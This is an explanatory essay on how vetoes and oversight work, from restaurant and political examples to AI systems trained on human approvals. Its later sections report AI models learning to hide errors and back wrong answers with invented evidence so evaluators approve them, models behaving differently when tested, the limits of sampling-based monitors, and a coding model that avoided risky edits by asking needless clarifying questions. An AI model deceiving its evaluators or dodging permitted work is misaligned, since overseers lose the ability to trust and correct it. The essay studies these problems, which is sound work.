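Suppose the owner loses 1 by reading a menu and 10 if a bad menu gets past her. The chef gains 1 if a bad menu gets through and loses 4 if she catches it. If she never read the menus, he would always submit bad ones, so she would start reading them all. He would then stop submitting bad menus, and she would stop reading. The only equilibrium therefore has both of them acting at random. She reads 20 per cent of the menus, so his expected gain from submitting a bad one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. He submits a bad menu 10 per cent of the time, so reading saves her an average of 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same amount she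 loses by reading.

She therefore vetoes 2 per cent of the menus, or about one a year, while about four bad ones a year get through. A harsher penalty doesn't help. If the chef lost 9 when caught, the owner would read only 10 per cent of the menus, enough to keep him indifferent. The veto rate would halve, and slightly more bad menus would get through.

In this game vetoes do have to happen now and then, but they are a by-product of reading, which is the habit the owner has to keep up. If she could commit to reading slightly more than a fifth of the menus, chosen at random, and the chef believed her, he would never submit a bad one. She would then cast no vetoes, and her average cost per menu would fall from 1 to about 0.2.

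### Programs that learned to agree

An inspection game assumes that each side has worked out how the other behaves. In practice, people learn this from experience, and an unused veto gives them little to learn from. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) shows that groups that decide by consensus face this problem.

In their model, a proposal passes unless a member vetoes it. A member supports it if she likes it enough to outweigh the drawbacks of taking a public position. She vetoes it if she gains more from blocking it now than she would lose in future cooperation. Otherwise she stands aside. The record then looks the same whether she mildly likes the proposal, mildly dislikes it, or strongly opposes it but wants to stay on good terms.

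One test of how such groups learn used pairs of simple computer programs that took turns making either a modest or a demanding proposal. The responding program benefited from modest proposals but gained slightly by vetoing demanding ones. Each program could let the other's demanding proposals pass in normal times and veto them during a dispute. The threat of those vetoes would discourage either side from starting a dispute.

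This arrangement is credible only if the chance of another round is between about 22 and 34 per cent. If the chance is lower, the programs have too little to lose by vetoing in normal times. If it is higher, the relationship is worth more, and a program in a dispute does better to let a demanding proposal through because that may end the dispute. Its threat to veto is then not credible.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina trained 1,000 pairs of programs for two million rounds at each of many settings. When the chance of another round was 23 in 24, the programs agreed in 95.1 per cent of the final rounds. In 88.9 per cent of pairs, neither program could gain by breaking its rule in the situations that the pair's rules normally led to. Only 0.3 per cent of pairs met that standard in every situation, including disputes. Disputes made up 0.1 per cent of the final rounds, so the programs had hardly ever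 tested their responses to them.

Lack of practice is a plausible cause of these failures, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect. The result also depends on the programs' starting expectations. Programs that started with positive expectations of every action agreed less often, in 76.6 per cent of rounds, and 38 to 39 per cent of pairs of these programs passed the full check.

More practice didn't restore the threat. When the researchers put the original pairs into a dispute 100 times, the share of programs ready to veto the kind of proposal they themselves would make in a dispute fell to 18.6 per cent, compared with 38.8 per cent among programs with equal training but no imposed disputes. Many had learned to give way, but anyone watching only the outcomes would have missed the change, because proposals passed with somebody standing aside equally often in both groups. This effect, too,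 largely disappeared when the programs started with positive expectations.

Van Elteren and Kleshnina also examined 366 proposals to the meetings of the Antarctic Treaty countries, where any country with decision rights can block a measure. The meetings adopted 80 per cent of proposals to revise existing arrangements straight away, but only 38 per cent of proposals for new ones. The gap shrinks from 42 to 28 percentage points after allowing for differences in topic and period. A revision may involve only a small change, and if it fails, the old arrangement often stays in force. But many revisions are scheduled reviews, and countries can revise only what they have already agreed on. Delay also accounts for much of the gap. In a smaller sample, 97 per cent of revisions and 83 per cent of new proposals succeeded within two meetings.

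The minutes recorded an outright failure to agree on only 7 per cent of the new proposals, and the meetings deferred or referred 30 per cent. Some of those deferrals may hide a firm objection. In 2022 all but one member of the treaty's environmental committee supported special protection for the emperor penguin, and in 2026 China still called it premature. Meanwhile, China co-proposed a revised plan for a single penguin colony, which passed. When a country objects openly for years, the others have little doubt about its resolve, even if nobody records a veto.

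### Vetoes that fell quiet

According to the UK Parliament's *Royal Assent*, the monarch's approval of bills is now a formality. A king who refused a bill today would probably start a constitutional crisis, and few bills could be bad enough to justify that. The same reasoning applies as for the owner who hates arguments, except that the consequences of a refusal have grown steadily worse over three centuries without one.

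The monarch also has a separate and less famous power, royal consent. Ministers must ask for it when a proposal affects the Crown's interests, before Parliament has finished with the bill. OCCRP's *Queen Elizabeth II Accused of Lobbying U.K. Government* reports that ministers sought consent for more than 1,000 proposals during Elizabeth II's reign. The Conversation's *The Queen's Gambit* describes documents from 1973, found by *The Guardian*, that show the Queen's private solicitor lobbying officials to change a bill that would have revealed her shareholdings. The officials changed the bill, and Verfassungsblog (2021) explains that the new exception covered shares owned by heads of state, governments and other political bodies.

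Buckingham Palace replied, in a statement quoted by The London Economic, that the monarch's role is "purely formal" and that consent is always granted. The Queen could still have influenced bills, because officials who change a bill beforehand give her no reason to refuse. But the Palace also said that the monarch grants consent only on ministers' advice. If so, a refusal would have broken a convention, much as a refusal of assent would. Her influence in 1973 is well documented, but her solicitor may have succeeded more because of early notice of the bill and officials' deference to her than because they feared a veto.

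Canada's federal cabinet can strike down any provincial law within a year, a power called disallowance. Dalwood (2024) counts 65 uses between 1867 and 1896, 31 from then until 1920, and 16 from then until 1943. The cabinet last used the power in 1943, to strike down an Alberta law against leasing land to "any enemy alien or Hutterite". According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reservation and Disallowance* (2019), the cabinet rarely used the power after 1911, but briefly revived it after Alberta elected a Social Credit government in 1935.

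The second period without a disallowance, which began in 1943, has lasted much longer. Dalwood reports a broad consensus among scholars that convention has made the power obsolete, although it remains in the written constitution. The power declined partly because prime ministers began leaving disputes over provincial jurisdiction to the courts, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Can the Federal Government Disallow Québec's 'Anti-Religious Symbols' Act?*. Provinces still had to anticipate that their laws might be rejected, but by judges instead of the cabinet. The lack of disallowances is therefore poor evidence that provinces have been careful not to offend the cabinet.

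American presidents before 1829 rarely used the veto, yet they kept the power and, it seems, their influence on legislation. They cast 10 vetoes, while McCarty's statistical model, based on later presidents, predicts 54. Most of George Washington's cabinet wanted him to veto aggressively to set a precedent, and even Thomas Jefferson, who distrusted a strong presidency, suggested that he look for bills to veto. Washington still waited three years before casting his first veto.

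James Monroe had not yet vetoed anything in 1820, but people took the threat of a veto seriously. They knew he intended to veto a bill restricting slavery in Missouri, and he drafted a veto message. Congress admitted Missouri without the restriction and banned slavery only in territory further north, and Monroe signed. McCarty thinks Monroe's position helped to force the compromise. Congress had other reasons to compromise, so the episode is better evidence that the threat was believable than that it decided the outcome.

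The main difference from Britain and Canada seems to be that Americans never came to regard a veto as improper. States adopted 34 new or revised constitutions between 1800 and 1850, and none dropped the governor's veto or limited it to unconstitutional or badly drafted bills. Critics objected when Andrew Jackson began to veto bills more freely, but he could still do it.

### The price of a veto for show

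If a proposer knows what the principal will refuse, and she can refuse it with little loss to herself, she never needs to use the veto. If he is unsure, he will probably test her sooner or later with a proposal she dislikes. She will want to refuse it anyway, and she needs to, since letting it through would confirm his doubts. Friedrich's requirement of at least one reversal is different because it concerns what an outside observer can conclude.

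The case for regular use is strongest when people are starting to treat the absence of vetoes as a promise not to veto. If the principal waits until that expectation is firmly established, even a justified veto may do too much harm to be worth using. The principal may also need to veto a proposal from a new proposer who has never seen a refusal, if nothing else convinces him that one is possible.

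Jefferson's advice to look for something to veto is riskier. Suppose an owner with an ideal point of 0.6 refuses a menu at 1, although she prefers it to last week's menu at 0. She loses 0.2 that week. If the chef decides that she is the extreme type and offers 0.5 from then on, she gains 0.3 a week. If he realises that she was bluffing, she gets nothing in return for the loss.

An owner whose ideal point is 0.9 loses by vetoing a menu at 1 to prove that she is paying attention, even if the chef believes her. The veto leaves her with a menu 0.9 from her ideal point instead of 0.1. The chef then retreats to 0.5, which is 0.4 away, and keeps offering it because he thinks she likes plain food. Vetoing that menu too would only make him more cautious, so she would have to tell him what she likes.

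## What if the proposer anticipates what the principal can see?

Most of the chefs so far have tried to predict which menus the owner would dislike. The chef who wrote "seafood of the day" and served oysters knew she would refuse oysters, so he predicted what she would notice instead. Both kinds of prediction reduce the number of vetoes. The principal never ends up worse off than under the status quo if the proposer correctly predicts what she would refuse knowing all the facts, but she can end up much worse off if the proposer predicts which faults she will miss.

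Suppose the owner vetoes a menu only when she notices something in it that she objects to. Let h be the share of submitted menus that she would refuse if she knew everything about them, and let d be the chance that she notices what is wrong with such a menu. Her veto rate is then h × d.

| | Menus she would refuse if fully informed (h) | Chance she notices (d) | Veto rate | Unwanted menus served, per 100 submitted |
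|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chef | 20% | 50% | 10% | 10 |
| Chef who has learned her tastes | 4% | 50% | 2% | 2 |
| Chef who has learned what she misses | 20% | 10% | 2% | 18 |

The veto rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent whether the chef learns the owner's tastes or learns what she fails to notice. But the owner gets far fewer unwanted menus in the first case and nearly twice as many in the second.

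Punishing the chef for vetoes may not help her tell these cases apart. By the proposal formula, he submits a menu if its chance of approval is at least k/(g + k), where g is his gain from an approval and k is his loss from a veto. A menu that she would refuse if she knew the facts has a 1 − d chance of approval, so he submits it if d is at most g/(g + k). If he gains 1 and loses 9, he submits bad menus when her chance of noticing the faults is at most 10 per cent. If he loses 99, the limit drops to 1 per cent. The heavier penalty keeps out more bad menus, but she is very unlikely to catch the ones he still submits.

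### Patrols and alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for a principal to find out what she has been missing. In a "police patrol", she inspects the work herself, as when a restaurant owner tastes the fish before it leaves the kitchen. With a "fire alarm", she waits for somebody who knows about the work to report a problem, as when a diner complains about the fish.

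In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) recount an argument about why Congress seemed to neglect its oversight of federal agencies. Administrative procedures give private groups opportunities to tell Congress when an agency departs from its wishes. This takes Congress less work than constant inspection, and an agency that expects a complaint may behave well enough to avoid one. A lack of inspections therefore doesn't show that Congress has given up control, just as a lack of hearings didn't show it in Weingast and Moran's study of the Federal Trade Commission.

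An alarm is useful only if the principal has some reason to believe it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modelled a principal who must accept or reject an agency's proposal without knowing exactly what it would do. She can spend resources to find out, or she can listen to an informed person who tells her, perhaps falsely, whether the proposal is better or worse for her than the status quo. Lupia and McCubbins found that she can learn from the message if lying carries a penalty, if someone might verify the message, or if she and the informant probably want the same outcome. She can also learn from the fact that the agency made a proposal at all, because if proposing takes substantial resources, the agency presumably wants more than a trivial change.

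Suppose a fish supplier tells the restaurant's owner that the chef's new menu is bad for her. The new menu uses less fish, so a veto would be worth $500 to him. But if she finds out about one lie in five and would then cancel a contract worth $5,000 to him, lying would cost him $1,000 on average, more than he would gain from the veto. She can therefore believe him, even though he would like a veto.

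If none of these conditions holds and patrols require too many resources, the principal can still reject proposals but can't tell which ones deserve it. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that delegating a decision then amounts to abdicating it, since the results depend on whether the agent happens to share her goals.

A proposer can also learn where alarms fail. Cameron and Gordon describe Canice Prendergast's work on officials who provide services. Clients complain when an official wrongly denies them a benefit but not when he wrongly grants one. In the restaurant, diners complain about small portions but have no reason to report large ones that the owner can't afford. Cameron and Gordon also describe a study of American appeals courts in which a dissenting judge acts as an alarm for the Supreme Court. A judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the Supreme Court stops paying attention.

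Many alarms come too late for a veto. A diner can complain about the fish only after the owner has approved it and the chef has cooked it. A restaurant can therefore have a veto rate near zero and still receive many complaints.

### Proposals the principal can't judge

Even an attentive principal may lack the expertise to judge a proposal, but she can still ask why the proposer chose it over his other options. *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, by the economists Ali, Mihm and Siga, shows how asking this can lead her to reject proposals that would have benefited her.

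Suppose the chef has several possible menus each week and submits one. The owner can't judge menus herself, but with probability λ a friend who knows about food helps her, and then she judges them perfectly. The chef doesn't know in advance whether the friend will be there.

Let C be the value to the chef of his favourite menu, and let M be the value to him of the best menu that also benefits the owner. Both measure his gain over last week's menu. If the two menus differ, his favourite must be one that harms her. Suppose she trusts him and approves any menu that she can't judge. The menu worth M is then certain to pass, while his favourite passes only if the friend is away. He submits his favourite if (1 − λ)C > M, which we can rearrange as

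(C − M)/M > λ/(1 − λ)

The left-hand side is his proportional gain from picking the menu that harms her. If the friend is present a quarter of the time, the right-hand side is one third, so he submits his favourite whenever it is worth more than a third more to him than the best menu that benefits both. If M is 1.5 and C is 2.4, his favourite is worth 0.75 × 2.4 = 1.8 to him on average, which is more than 1.5, so he submits it.

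In the paper's main example, a menu worth x to the chef is worth 2 − x to the owner. The values of x come from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so small values are common and large ones are rare. About 86 per cent of possible menus benefit both, so the owner would do well to approve one picked at random. But the chef doesn't pick at random from the eight menus available to him.

If the owner approved every menu that she can't judge, the chef would submit too many harmful ones. If she vetoed them all, he would gain nothing from a harmful menu and would submit good ones, some of which she would then veto. In the only equilibrium, she approves a menu that she can't judge with a probability, α, of about 17 per cent. The right-hand side of the chef's condition becomes λ/((1 − λ)α), or about 2, so he submits a harmful menu only if it is worth about three times as much to him as the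 good one.

The table compares this equilibrium, in the third row, with what would happen if she followed simpler rules, under the same assumptions about the menus.

| Chance the friend is there | Menus the owner approves without the friend | Submitted menus that benefit her | Veto rate | Harmful menus served, per 100 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | All | 31% | 0% | 69 |
| 25% | All | 38% | 16% | 47 |
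| 25% | 17% | 84% | 66% | 2 |
| 25% | None | Nearly 100% | 75% | 0 |

In equilibrium, 84 per cent of the chef's menus would benefit the owner, but she approves only 34 per cent. She can judge a quarter of the menus and approves 84 per cent of those, but only 17 per cent of the rest, so her overall approval rate is 0.25 × 0.84 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.34. Roughly four in five of her vetoes fall on menus that would have benefited her. An auditor who saw a veto rate of 66 per cent might suspect the chef of constant misconduct, although the chef behaves well in most weeks. In the first row, the owner can judge none of the menus and vetoes none, and most of them harm her.

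The veto rate can also fall without any change in the proposals. If the friend were there half the time, the chef would submit the same mixture of menus, but the owner would approve about half of those she couldn't judge. The veto rate would fall from 66 per cent to about a third. The owner would gain because she could judge more menus, and the chef would gain because more of his would pass.

More choice makes the mistrust worse. As the number of possible menus grows, the share of good proposals in this example approaches 100 per cent, while the approval rate falls towards 25 per cent. With hundreds of menus available, the chef can find one that barely benefits the owner and another that harms her badly. She gains so little from a good proposal that even a slight risk of a bad one deters her. So a proposer who can produce hundreds of drafts may find it harder to win trust than one who can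 produce three.

Both would do better if the chef could commit to submitting only menus that benefit her. His average gain would rise from 0.58 to 1.47, and hers from 0.1 to 0.53. Even choosing the menu at random would be better for both than having no such commitment, with gains of 0.90 for him and 1.03 for her.

Requiring the chef to submit two menus for the owner to choose between can help or backfire. If the owner can never judge menus, she should trust a single proposal only if the chef had at most three menus to choose from. She can trust a pair if he had up to six, because he has to include his second favourite. But with eight menus and a friend who comes a quarter of the time, asking for two lowers the approval rate from about a third to a quarter. The chef can then submit one menu to please the friend and a harmful one in case the friend is away, and the owner rejects both if she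 can't tell them apart.

These percentages come from one invented distribution, and the model assumes the owner knows the odds and reasons perfectly about the chef's motives. Ali, Mihm and Siga see similar suspicion in the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles in 1919, when critics thought President Wilson had drafted one article to take power from Congress. Senators also objected to the treaty's substance, so the episode illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it well.

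### A robot that doesn't ask

The chef hides things because he wants something the owner doesn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) shows that a hidden danger can get past a supervisor even when the proposer gains nothing from hiding it.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors can detect whether a shelf bracket is about to give way, but its supervisor can't see the sensor data. If the shelf is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 on average to the robot and supervisor together. If the bracket is failing, it is worth −840, because the stack will probably topple. Stopping the retrieval is worth 0. The robot can go ahead or ask the supervisor to check, which reduces their combined value by 100. She can stop the retrieval only if the robot asks.

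The supervisor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the retrieval is hazardous. From her point of view, it is worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = 49

so she would let it go ahead. She would want to stop it only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34 per cent.

Suppose the robot detects a failing bracket. If the supervisor treats a request as a routine prompt, her estimate stays at 30 per cent and she approves the retrieval anyway. The robot would have spent 100 on asking without preventing the accident. It predicts this, so it doesn't ask, and the stack probably falls. The supervisor has vetoed nothing, and the robot predicted her reaction correctly.

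If the supervisor understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, a request would raise her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30 to 100 per cent, and she would stop the retrieval. They would lose the 100 spent on asking instead of 840. Across 100 warehouses with these odds, supervisors would veto about 30 retrievals if oversight worked and none if it failed.

Tong assumes that some supervisors might not mind a toppled stack, and that the robot can't tell which ones would. Asking is still worthwhile if the chance that this supervisor would object is above 100/840, or about 12 per cent, provided she treats the request as a warning. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the proposer can be its own fire alarm. The robot has no motive to lie, so the alarm fails only because the supervisor doesn't recognise the request as a warning.

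Suspicion has a different effect here than in the restaurant. If the supervisor had put the chance of a hazard at 35 per cent instead of 30, she would have been ready to stop the retrieval, and the robot would have asked. A little more suspicion would have prevented the accident without blocking any safe retrievals, because the robot doesn't ask about those.

Tong's result depends on the robot having very few choices. It can't drop the plan or tell the supervisor what its sensors show, although a robot that shared her aims would presumably do one or the other. It is also odd that she learns nothing from a request the robot had to give something up to make. This would be more plausible if she saw so many requests that she had stopped treating them as warnings. Tong suggests keeping requests scarce so that they stay informative.

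The failure also tends to correct itself if the situation repeats. In the example, a hazardous retrieval has a 90 per cent chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, and a safe one never does either. A single accident therefore shows the supervisor that the retrieval was hazardous, which the robot already knew. The robot could teach her this with less damage by asking once, even if she ignores the first request, provided she takes the next one seriously. Either way, she would learn more slowly if the damage appeared months later or looked like bad luck.

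### Training on what evaluators see

Training can lead an AI system to exploit what people miss, even if the system never explicitly forecasts their reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a system's outputs, and developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements. They then adjust the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If evaluators reward an answer because they missed its errors, the training favours similar answers.

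*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when evaluators see only part of what a system did. In its main example, an AI assistant installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so an empty log could mean that the installation failed or that the assistant never tried it.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure that the user can see is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user discovers it later. Installing openly is worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average, and installing with the errors hidden is worth 3 − 4 = −1. But if an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a probability p that it conceals a failure, and otherwise rates it 0, hiding errors gets an average rating of 3 − 4p. This is higher than 1 whenever p is below one half, so training will teach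 the assistant to hide its errors unless the evaluators are quite suspicious.

Too much suspicion causes another problem. In a second example, an evaluator doubts that a silent installation succeeded, so the assistant learns to produce a long, tedious log to prove it. Lang and colleagues call this "overjustification", and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving that they did last week's work. They call the hiding of errors "deceptive inflation". They proved that if training on such feedback does not produce the best behaviour, the resulting behaviour must involve overjustification, deceptive inflation or both. The proof assumes unlimited feedback and perfect optimisation, and that the same behaviour always looks the same to the evaluator.

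Unlike the owner in *The Cherry-Picking Trap*, these evaluators don't adjust for how the system chose its behaviour. An ideal evaluator who knew exactly how the system behaved overall would give correct feedback even without seeing each result. Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the evaluator could see and believed. In three of four small simulations, this produced the best behaviour where ordinary training had failed.

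In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge the models' output from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

After the models were trained, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Vetoes therefore fell, although the outputs were hardly any more accurate. In one version of the reading task, evaluators approved 41 per cent of wrong answers before training and 65 per cent afterwards. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for.

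This is direct evidence that a veto rate can fall because a model learns what evaluators miss, but it doesn't show how common the problem is today. The models were tiny by current standards, and the evaluators were working quickly. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This built the evaluators' habits into the training, which a developer who relied on hurried reviewers might do by accident.

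AI agents carry out long tasks with many steps, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone and need to supervise it while it works. Lang and colleagues' installation example shows why, since a reviewer who reads only the log can't detect an error that isn't in it. Inspections can also be unrepresentative, because some models can recognise a test and may behave differently during it.

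*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a hypothetical system with both patrols and alarms, in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read conversations and flag bomb threats. Staff check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the agent's flags with what they learn from other sources. They need the unflagged sample to find threats the agent missed, because checking flagged conversations can reveal only its false alarms.

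Sampling works poorly for rare faults. If the agent misses a threat in one of every 100,000 unflagged conversations, staff who read 1,000 of them have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding a missed threat. An informant's tip could reveal one even if staff had read few conversations, but only if somebody outside the system knew about the plot.

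## What happens to rejection data when AI proposers learn from vetoes?

An AI system can comply in advance only if it forecasts a veto and acts on the forecast. Language models sometimes fail to do this even when they have the information they need.

Fuad Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, represent three groups in a negotiation, and told each copy to do as well as it could for its own side. The requester asked for a particular plan, the proposer decided which single plan to put to a vote, and that plan passed only with the approval of all three representatives. Otherwise the groups got their fallback payoffs, so each representative had a veto. One game had these plans:

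| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| The requester's choice | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| The proposer's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 |

The proposer had access to all the payoffs and the rule that it needed three yes votes. It still offered a plan under which the requester's group would lose 9 points. The requester vetoed the plan, and the proposer's group got 41 points. Either compromise would have given the proposer's group at least 51.

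Most of the 60 games went this way, and the proposer won agreement to a plan that benefited everyone in only 6. Two of the four plans in each game would have benefited everyone, so picking at random would have put such a plan to the vote in about 30 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, the proposer won agreement in 31 games. It could have worked out these counts itself, but being given them cut the veto rate from 90 to 48 per cent.

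The voters were easy to predict. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose vetoed the other 83. In an earlier part of the study, Ali also instructed GPT-4.1, the proposer, to assume that voters support a gain and oppose a loss. Together with the counts, this instruction raised the number of compromise offers from 1 to 9 in 12 games, though nobody voted on them.

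The study was small and artificial, with known payoffs, one final offer per game, and the same model playing every role. Both models tested date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 are far more capable. The results show that models don't automatically have foresight, but they are poor evidence of how often today's best models lack it.

Newer results are mixed. The bargaining agent in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) anticipates rejection only because its designers wrote the forecast into its rules. It offers people at least 37 per cent of the pot and other AI agents at least 26 per cent, since people often refuse lopsided splits even when refusing leaves them worse off. It also offers more than any amount the other side has already refused.

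Chen, Chen and Vong (2026), in *Visible but Not Avoided*, found that three open models often repeated proposals that had already failed. The models chose from 40 possible edits to improve another AI agent, and an automatic test kept an edit only if it raised accuracy enough. Although the models could see recent failures, between 28 and 63 per cent of their valid proposals repeated a combination that the test had already evaluated. In a separate check, where they hadn't picked most of the rejected edits themselves, the models rarely chose a rejected edit. In their own work, they kept returning to rejected edits that they had favoured earlier.

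More capable models may not be more likely to heed a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested whether AI agents would decline to answer when a search tool refused to supply results. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model tested, declined no more often than Sonnet 5.5. However, a model may take a human veto more or less seriously than a search tool's refusal.

### Learning when to ask

Training can teach a model when to expect an intervention. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) take an agent with fixed behaviour and add a policy that decides, at each step, whether the agent acts alone or asks. At the same moment, an overseer decides whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The agent's action goes ahead unless the agent asks and the overseer has chosen to oversee, in which case the overseer can replace the action.

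The agent and the overseer get the same reward, which falls when the agent does something unsafe, when it asks, and when the overseer oversees. In one experiment, an unsafe step lowers the reward by 50, and asking and overseeing lower it by 0.1 each. If we ignore any detour, the agent should ask and the overseer should oversee whenever the chance of an unsafe step is above 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent.

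In that experiment, an agent learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The overseer knew which moves avoided the lava but not where the agent was going, and replaced dangerous moves with safe ones chosen at random. Safety violations fell from about 15 per cent to zero. The agent also learned not to ask, and the overseer not to oversee, on safe stretches, and the rates of both fell from about half of all steps to 28 per cent.

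The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant had ambiguous instructions, such as a request to give guests access to a smart lock. Two language models learned the roles of agent and overseer. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer's choices were almost the same.

Overman and Bayati also proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by acting alone instead of asking can't make the human worse off by doing so. When the two share a reward, as they did in these experiments, this is true almost by definition. The proof also covers some cases where the rewards differ, provided the human doesn't benefit from the asking itself.

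The set-up is more favourable than most workplaces. A language model plays the human, and if it oversees when the agent asks, the next step is always safe. The designers must also specify what counts as unsafe, and the training penalises an unsafe action even if the agent never asked about it. A proposer that learns only from vetoes gets no such correction for proposals it doesn't make.

### From verdicts to forecasts

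Coding assistants provide better evidence from everyday use. They suggest code while a programmer types, and the programmer either accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or rejects it by typing on, which is a very small veto. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes an assistant that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from these acceptances and rejections.

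In their simplified example, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. It therefore does best by suggesting only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent, as the submission rule for the chef and the plaintiff implies. The actual reward is more complicated, but the result was similar. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

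Suppose users accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. The new one would make 79 suggestions in the same situations, and users would accept 32 per cent of them, again about 25. Rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Users would get as many useful suggestions with fewer interruptions, but the company would have 28 per cent fewer rejections to learn from.

A developer can also leave the proposer unchanged and add a filter. The developer records approvals and vetoes, trains a model on them to predict approval, and uses it to remove drafts that are likely to be vetoed. The principal then vetoes fewer of the remaining proposals, and the developer retrains the model on the new record. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, built such a model from 66,329 interactions at a large technology company, and it was right about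 97 per cent of the time. One of the best predictors was the programmer's past acceptance rate, so a programmer who rejected many suggestions in a bad week might see fewer good ones afterwards.

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, estimated how much a filter would lose, using data on 535 programmers and an early version of GitHub Copilot. Of every 1,000 suggestions, programmers had accepted 225. The filter could hide 529 of the 1,000, and programmers had rejected 91.3 per cent of those. But they had accepted the other 46, so the filter would also hide about a fifth of the suggestions they wanted. The acceptance rate would rise from 22.5 to about 38 per cent. (The paper gives 45.6 per cent, but its formula subtracts only about 10 of the 46.)

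Mozannar and colleagues could count the 46 because the programmers had seen every suggestion. Once a filter like this is running, programmers never see the suggestions it hides, so nobody can count its mistakes in the same way.

A proposer can also raise its approval rate by proposing less at a time. Mozannar and colleagues used their forecast to score fragments of correct solutions to 164 programming problems. When the program already contained some of the solution, the highest-scoring fragment came from the first fifth of the solution in more than 60 problems. In at least 40, that fragment was a single token, the small unit of text a language model handles. *The road to better completions* reports that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance, then realised this could favour short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted code programmers keep.

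### A thousand vetoes become ten

Cursor is unlikely to run short of rejections at 400 million requests a day, but most principals make far fewer decisions. Suppose an AI system submits 10,000 draft contract clauses a year to a company's legal director. If she vetoes 10 per cent, she provides 1,000 examples of what she won't accept. If the system learns from them and the veto rate falls to 0.1 per cent, she provides only 10 the next year.

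By a common rule of thumb, a simple statistical forecast needs about ten vetoes for each factor it takes into account, such as the size of the contract or the country. Ten vetoes could therefore support one factor, while a thousand could support about a hundred. The 9,990 approvals don't make up for the shortage of vetoes. GitHub found a similar limit when it trained a model to suggest edits, because good examples couldn't explicitly teach the model what makes a suggestion bad.

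If the vetoes stop altogether, the approvals still limit how high the veto rate might be. Suppose the director would veto a share r of clauses like those submitted. The chance that she approves n in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when r is about 3/n, so the 95 per cent upper bound on the veto rate is about 3/n. For 10,000 approvals the bound is 0.03 per cent, and for a year of 52 menus it is nearly 6 per cent.

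Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial records no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for it, and we can ask a similar question about the director's approvals.

The calculation also assumes that the approvals are independent. If the 10,000 clauses consist of 100 groups of 100 near-identical copies, and the director judges every copy in a group alike, she has made only 100 separate decisions. The bound is then about 3 per cent. The bound also covers only clauses like those the system submitted. If the system discarded another 1,000 drafts, she might have approved all of them or none, and even her approving every submitted clause wouldn't narrow that range.

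### Mistakes that leave no record

Suppose the director's veto rate stays at 0.1 per cent for the three years after the first. The system's record then contains 1,030 vetoes, and 97 per cent of them are from the first year. If her wishes have changed since then, the record mostly describes what she used to want. The developers could delete the old vetoes, but that would leave the system only 30 to learn from.

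Her vetoes will show if she has become stricter about clauses the system still submits, but not if she has become more lenient, because the system will keep discarding clauses she would now approve. The chef had the same problem when a more adventurous owner took over, except that he might learn her tastes by hearing her talk about food.

A system's forecast can also be too pessimistic from the start, and its caution then prevents correction, as with the agency whose lawyers feared the courts too much. If the system discards any draft it rates below a 50 per cent chance of approval and wrongly rates a clause at 30 per cent, it never submits the clause and so never gets a decision that could correct the forecast.

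Something similar happened with Composer, another Cursor model, which edits code on request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Without a fix, it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed because it was tracking how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

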